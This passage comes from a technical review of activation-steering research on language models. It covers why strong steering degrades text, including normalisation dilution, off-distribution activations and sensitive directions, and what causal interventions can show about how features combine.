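| Category | Trait score with steering | Trait score with written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked worst for public figures, and text quality also declined early for them. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. Their claim seems too general, because swapping "France" for "China" inside a Claude model made it retrieve facts about China. Bas and Novak used the same layer for every behaviour, which may have been the wrong one for retrieving facts about a person.

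### What normalisation does to a long vector

Part of the damage may be simple arithmetic. Before each attention and MLP layer, the model rescales the activation h to a fixed length, which depends only on the number of dimensions d:

rescaled activation = √d × h / ‖h‖

*Angular Steering* (2025) points out that this step removes any change in length, so the layer responds only to the activation's direction. Suppose steering adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long. The total length grows by a factor of √(1 + r²), and rescaling shrinks every feature that doesn't overlap with the vector by the same factor:

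| Length of vector relative to activation (r) | Existing features, relative to before | Steered direction, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 45% | 89% |
| 4 | 24% | 97% |

Luo and colleagues found that steering often needs a vector at least as long as the activation. Doubling r from 2 to 4 barely strengthens the concept but nearly halves everything else, which would explain why the effect levels off while the text gets worse. Some features also drop below their thresholds. In the earlier made-up example, "say Austin" has a threshold of 2, and steering with r = 1 lowers its input from 2.6 to 1.84, so it becomes inactive. Adding several vectors usually makes this worse, because their sum is longer.

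*Angular Steering* proposes rotating the activation towards the concept, which keeps the activation's length constant. But a 45-degree rotation reduces the other features to 71 per cent (cos 45°) of their original size, just as adding a vector as long as the activation does.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares methods that turn the activation by the same angle and so dilute its features equally at the next layer. At high strengths, a method that kept the activation's original length raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a model) much more than one that let the activation grow, possibly because later layers add their own outputs to the residual stream. If the activation grows, the old features keep their size relative to those outputs, whereas restoring the original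 length shrinks them.

### Leaving the region of ordinary activations

Xu and colleagues explain the loss of utility differently. They assume that a layer's activations on ordinary inputs nearly always lie in or near a low-dimensional region of activation space, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. Strong steering moves activations out of the region, making them off-distribution.

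They describe the loss with a factor D, which is 1 where the line of steering meets the region and falls towards zero with distance. For a positive strength m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D(m) + b′

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region, and L and p determine how quickly D falls. The number α measures how well the steering direction matches the concept, and the other letters are constants. Increasing m raises preference through αm and lowers it through D, but affects utility only through D.

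The formulas fit the measurements closely, with R² (the share of variation they explain) above 0.95 for preference in most settings and typically above 0.97 for utility. Changing the model's weights instead of adding a vector produced curves with similar shapes.

But a good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. Negative strengths have their own m₀, L and p, so the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, and the fit doesn't use any measurement of distance from ordinary activations. Normalisation alone also produces a curve of this form. When m₀ = 0, L = 1 and p = ½, D(m) is 1/√(1 + m²), which is exactly the factor by which a perpendicular vector dilutes existing features. So the formulas would fit even if dilution caused all the damage.

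*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It fits a curved surface to the model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, then compares steering along that surface with steering in a straight line. Steering along the surface changed the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line took them through combinations far from its normal answers. If the days form a perfect circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days themselves. An activation can therefore be off-distribution without being unusually long, a case that dilution doesn't explain.

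### Moving steered activations back

If strong steering fails because it makes activations unnatural, making them more natural should help. Luo and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. They trained it to remove noise from activations, using a billion examples from Llama models processing web text. This taught it what typical activations look like.

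To correct a steered activation, they first put it on a standard scale and mixed it with random noise:

noisy activation = 0.5 × steered activation + 0.5 × noise

The diffusion model then removed the noise in 20 steps. This brought the activation closer to natural ones while keeping much of the concept.

At the same level of fluency, corrected text showed more of the intended concept than uncorrected text. This held for SAE features and persona vectors in Llama 8B, and for a positive sentiment vector in Llama 1B. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. Strong steering still reduced fluency, even with the correction. With a vector for an "evil" persona, corrected text at strength 3 scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, the same as uncorrected text at strength 2.

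These results support the off-distribution account because the diffusion model was trained only on natural activations, with no information about the concept or about fluency. Diffusion models trained with more compute modeled natural activations better and also gave better corrections. Weaker steering makes text more fluent but expresses the concept less strongly. The correction improved this trade-off, so it must have done more than weaken the steering.

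Moving steered activations back towards natural ones changes several things at once. It may restore features that the steering vector had diluted, or remove small parts of the vector that have a disproportionate effect on later layers. Comparing this correction with equally large changes in random directions would show whether moving towards natural activations matters, but not which of these effects restores fluency.

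When Luo and colleagues applied the same procedure to unsteered activations in Llama 8B, the language model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstruction. They suggest that SAE reconstructions are further from natural activations because the SAE trades accuracy for sparsity.

### Amplifying a trait does more damage than suppressing it

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including humour, sycophancy and evil. Coherence collapsed more steeply and at lower steering strengths when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it.

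The off-distribution account predicts this asymmetry if neutral responses are closer to the model's normal behaviour than extreme characters are. Dilution doesn't predict it if the vector is perpendicular to the activation, because adding and subtracting the vector then lengthen the activation equally. But if the activation already contains the trait, subtracting a little of the vector shortens it, so dilution could also contribute to the asymmetry. The comparison is also unfair for hallucination, one of the six traits, because the judge's definition of coherence included the absence of hallucinations.

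Standard benchmarks missed most of the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where open-ended text was incoherent. One likely reason is that multiple-choice answers are very short, so the model has little chance to build on its own errors. Scores on a test of instruction following fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence. It can be low for repetitive text, because each repetition is easy to predict.

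The damage from steering sometimes shows up in benchmark scores. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering every token of Llama-3.3-70B lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, even at settings they had chosen to preserve coherence.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from steering the residual stream, which carries many kinds of information besides the trait. They looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the difference between responses with and without each trait. In both models, the same three heads, all in one layer, ranked highest for all six traits. In Qwen, they ablated these heads and the highest-ranking heads in two other layers. The model then showed much less of a trait when instructed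 to show it, while its coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

They then steered only the outputs of the three heads. To compare methods, they calculated the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 when steering the three heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the MLP layer. Counting amplification and suppression separately, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads reached 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream just after the attention layer.

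The result suggests that what a steering vector contains matters as well as its length. A vector computed from the residual stream may include differences unrelated to the trait, and strong steering amplifies those too. This fits Bas and Novak's results for a "vegan" persona, where vectors computed from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. Incidental differences should mostly cancel out when more examples are used. But the heads may not be a general solution, because Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

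### A few sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that a small part of the vector does most of the damage. Their explanation uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's response bends as the vector changes in a given direction. If the change has a component sᵢ along direction i, and the curvature there is λᵢ, the curved part of the response is approximately

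½ (λ₁s₁² + λ₂s₂² + …)

Suppose 3 per cent of a vector's squared length lies along directions with a curvature of 100, and the rest along directions with a curvature of 1. The first part contributes 3 and the second 0.97, so 3 per cent of the squared length causes about three-quarters of this effect.

In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most sensitive directions typically made up 1 to 5 per cent of a steering vector's squared length. In Llama, a sensitive part with 2.6 per cent of the squared length accounted for essentially all the difference between steered and unsteered predictions. Removing the sensitive part improved the results in all 25 conditions tested, although it left the vector's direction almost unchanged (cosine above 0.97). For positive sentiment at one layer of Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

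Most of this evidence is about control rather than coherence, because classifiers scored the responses for the intended behaviour. In one task, though, steering strongly along only the sensitive directions produced mostly incoherent text. The curvature was also calculated for very small changes to the vector, using its effect on the first token of a response, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a vector several times as long as the activation.

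The curvature and off-distribution accounts could describe the same problem if models are most sensitive in directions along which natural activations hardly vary. Azizi and colleagues found that the sensitive directions overlap with the directions in which natural activations vary most about as little as random directions do, which leaves the question open. One test would be to remove the part of the steering vector that lies in the sensitive directions and increase the steering strength. If the text broke down at about the same strength as before, that part couldn't be the main cause.

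### What other remedies suggest about the cause

Xu and colleagues trained a steering vector to make one answer more probable than its opposite while keeping both likely. On AxBench in Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.65 out of 2 for concept, relevance and fluency combined, compared with 1.06 for a difference-in-means vector. An existing training method scored 1.56, so most of the gain came from training the vector rather than from their particular objective. Some directions evidently produce a concept with much less damage than others, as Izawa and colleagues and Azizi and colleagues would expect.

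Other remedies keep the same steering direction but apply it to fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether to steer each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens preserved over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxic text that came from steering all of them. Steering 70 per cent of tokens preserved over 75 per cent of the effect for fear and sadness. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition increased with the share of tokens steered.

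The better result from steering only half the tokens would make sense if damage accumulates over a response, because attention reads from earlier positions and the unsteered ones still hold natural activations. A simpler explanation is that steering every token was stronger than necessary. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed in this comparison, so steering half the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. They found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, which suggests that strength and frequency can partly replace each other and that steering every token at half strength might have worked as well.

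Herbster and colleagues chose the tokens by their activations instead of at random. If ρ is the activation's projection onto the steering direction v̂, and m is a threshold that separates wanted from unwanted behaviour, one of their methods applies

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) v̂, if ρ < m

and otherwise changes nothing. With m = 4 and α = 1, a projection of 1 becomes 7, and one of 3.9 becomes 4.1. Activation capping also leaves tokens above a threshold alone, but it raises the others only as far as the threshold.

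One test of this used conversations in which a system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to be dismissive while steering pushed it towards compassion. When every token was steered, coherence declined over ten turns and the model repeated itself more. With the threshold, coherence held and repetition increased less. In five-turn conversations about honesty, every method preserved coherence, but steering every token again caused the most repetition. Since a model reads its own earlier replies, repetition in one turn may encourage more in the next.

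These results suggest that much of the damage comes from changing activations that were already fine. Steering Llama towards honesty was an exception that supports this. A related method that moves every token below the threshold to one fixed target lowered benchmark scores there. Llama's activations from neutral text fell around or below the honesty threshold, so the method changed many of them unnecessarily.

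*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself so that, before each MLP layer, it rewrites the activation using only the most active features. Weak by-products of steering may therefore never reach the layer. Under steering, this model's fluency declined less steeply than an ordinary model's, and its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, it took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

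If the bottleneck helps by discarding by-products, most of the damage must come from small components that ordinary layers pass on and amplify. Mack and colleagues suggest this explanation, but steering scores aren't enough to confirm it. Recording what the bottleneck discards during steering would show whether those components are the sensitive directions that Azizi and colleagues describe.

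## What an intervention can prove about how features combine

When researchers replaced the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". It is tempting to conclude that the model ordinarily combines a state with "capital" to find the answer. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The answer changed because of these particular features, and not because of the size of the disturbance.
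2. The answer depends on the features together, not just on each one separately.
3. The model uses the features in the same way when nobody intervenes.
4. The features stand for what their labels say.

A random disturbance would hardly produce the right capital, so the first premise is safe here. The other three need more evidence. Each common method supports only part of the argument and needs its own control:

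| Method | What success establishes | Another possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The activation contains the information | The model never uses it | Change the activation and see whether the output follows |
| Ablation | The output depends on what the researchers removed | Any change of that size does damage | Remove random directions of equal size |
| Steering | The direction can produce the behaviour | The vector raises the score of the output words directly | Hold later features fixed, which blocks indirect paths |
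| Swap | Later steps treat the direction as the concept | Another part of the vector does the work | Swap only that other part |

The clamping test on the J-space combined the last two controls. Researchers also need to test the intervention on prompts it should not affect. For example, ablating Gemma's country modules hardly affected translation, while ablating its verb modules worsened performance on every task.

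### Random directions of equal size

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, with labels such as "philosophy of mind" and "AI self-disclaimer". Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at that strength could make the model respond to the same tasks with grammatical sentences that had placeholders where the content should be.

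The three vectors together have a length of about 955, so the researchers compared them with 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000. A detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, although the random directions did reduce the variety of words by about a third.

This is weaker evidence that the model needs the three features jointly. The combined change was almost twice as long as each single change, and a long enough change along one feature might also do damage. A fair test would compare changes of equal size, or measure the interaction with the four runs described earlier (both features, each alone, and neither). Even a clear interaction could result from off-distribution activations if the change is this large.

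The Dallas swap has a similar limitation, because it would give the same answer if the effects of "Texas" and "capital" simply added up.

### A path that the model does not normally use

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model doesn't use on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

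To patch along a direction v̂ of length 1, a researcher gives the activation the amount of v̂ that it has on another input:

h′ = h + (v̂ · h_other − v̂ · h) v̂

Suppose that x is 1 and the other input is 5:

| Patch along | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No direction | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

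The last patch works as well as the correct one, although it doesn't change the third number. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the second number. That change activates a path that is inactive on every ordinary input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model a sentence that introduces Mary and John, then mentions John again and stops where he is about to hand someone some milk. The model completes it with "Mary", using a signal for whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. They trained one direction to reverse this signal in the neurons of an MLP layer and another to reverse it in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.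 A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part of the activation that the layer's output weights map to zero. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three attention heads known to copy the name do not read.

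The MLP direction's effect comes mostly from its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer doesn't reproduce it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The residual stream direction passes the same tests. The researchers recommend searching the residual stream, because every update to a token position goes through it.

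### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can also reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part from the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the effect is 20 per cent of the original.

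That figure comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. Scaling the remainder back to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes this version of the test, because only one direction affects this network's output and both remainders point along it. We therefore can't tell from the tiny network whether the test works. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish between the two trained directions.

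The reply also argues that the MLP direction was never a convincing discovery, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. The model gets about 92 per cent of the original questions right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference still matters.

A second experiment used a direction trained on a single pair of facts to change the model's answers to factual prompts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and that researchers should test it on facts it was not trained on. Makelov and colleagues had already tested the name task with new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain that result.

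Both groups found an effective direction in the residual stream and very little in the MLP. They disagree about whether a dormant path is an illusion or a fact about the network's geometry. Either way, the existence of a dormant path does not show that the model uses it on ordinary inputs.

### Matching a model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a more precise meaning to the claim that a model combines features. Researchers write down an algorithm and map each of its variables to part of the model's activations. They then give one variable the value it has on another input, make the matching change in the model, and check whether the algorithm and the model give the same answer. The share of these tests in which the answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

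For the Dallas question, the algorithm could have one variable for the state and a step that looks up that state's capital. Setting the variable to the value it has for Oakland should make both the algorithm and the model answer "Sacramento". Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation of the activation space, so that each variable corresponds to a set of directions.

The definition does not require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without it, and given a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify each input from its activation and assign whatever values the algorithm requires.

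They tested this on the name task with Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one inner variable was the order of the names. A flexible map reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the structure. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

The flexible map failed on names absent from its training data. Testing on new cases is therefore an important safeguard, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Linear maps can also exceed the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too learn part of the task. A linear map can isolate the plane in which the days of the week form a circle, but it can miss representations such as nested shells.

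This objection applies less to swaps along J-lens vectors or differences in means, since nobody trains those directions to produce the swapped answer. The swaps still need tests on new prompts.

### Two features for "green"

Anthropic showed in May 2026 that the usual evidence for a feature's label may tell us little about what the feature does. When asked for the colour of grass, a Claude model had two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other didn't change it.

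The effective feature fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other fed into features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web design. This suggested that the second feature should matter when a prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

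They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. The score was

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. With five features, putting the right one second gives 0.25.

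| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text plus downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Connections helped more, but the sample was only ten groups and the best score was still far from 0. The researchers ranked the connections by virtual weights, corrected, as before, for how often features are active together. Predicting an effect before intervening is a stricter test than explaining it afterwards, because the researcher can't adjust the label to fit the result.

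A feature's label may also be accurate only at some steering strengths. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied in Qwen is most active where the model states that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When steered towards the feature at a strength of 500, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. An experiment at a single strength would have missed the change. Some outputs also passed standard checks for repetition and length even though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

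### What predicts whether a steering vector works

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training data that predict when a steering vector will be unreliable. For each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the average difference between activations for the two answers. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector.

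Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖difference between the two averages‖² / (sum of the variances within the two sets)

If the averages are 3 apart and each set has a total variance of 3, the ratio is 9/6 = 1.5. If each set has a variance of 18, the ratio is 9/36 = 0.25. Steerability here is the rate at which the model's preference for the wanted answer rises with steering strength. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in steerability. Controlling for the layer or the dataset hardly changed the correlation.

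To find out why, they built artificial activations from features with known directions. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other active features and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This supports the explanation that steering works when the training examples reveal the right direction. But the evidence from real models is correlational, and it covers only one steering method and changes in preference between fixed answers. A vector that passes the check could still make open-ended text incoherent.

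Even a reliable vector may not be the model's only representation of a behaviour. Braun trained vectors for each behaviour with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

### Why a failed vector does not show that a concept is absent

A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and nearly useless for controlling it. AxBench measured both on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2:

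| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

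The probes detected the concepts, so their poor steering scores cannot be due to the concepts being absent. One likely reason for the scores is that the best direction for reading a feature also cancels interference from other features. If two features u and v have a cosine of 0.9, the direction for reading u is (u − 0.9v)/0.19. Steering along it removes almost as much of v as it adds of u.

An intervention can also fail for other reasons. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The intervention may also be at the wrong layer. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the language vector worked well in earlier layers but did almost nothing in late ones. Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. A feature with no effect on one prompt may also control the answer to another, as the hex-code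 feature shows.

A negative result is more informative if the same vector works on a different prompt, and if the intervention fails on the original prompt at several layers and strengths and with directions found in several ways. That would be evidence that the model doesn't use the concept on that prompt, but the concept could still be present.

### SAE features against simpler methods

On AxBench, SAEs did worse than differences in means at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to the feature labels, because the automatic system that wrote them tended to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. Using labelled examples to choose features fixed detection but not steering.

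*Steering LLMs?* gets much better results from SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. It matches the features to tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It keeps the 50 best matches that also pass a test of their effect on the output, and tunes the steering strength for each feature. With tags from several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as written instructions.

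Dropping the test of output effects made little difference, so features that match a tag well usually also steer towards it. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels. AxBench therefore underestimated what SAE features can do. But AxBench started from a list of labels and tested the feature each one belonged to, while the newer method keeps only concepts for which it has found a good feature. Its results show that a dictionary contains effective features for some concepts, but not necessarily for every concept a researcher might need.

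Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. A difference in means scored about 0.3 at best on Gemma 2 9B in the original benchmark, but 1.06 in Xu and colleagues' later test on the same model. Written instructions still control a model best in these comparisons, but their success doesn't show which features the model combined. *Steering LLMs?* describes feature steering as controlled damage that is more useful in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.
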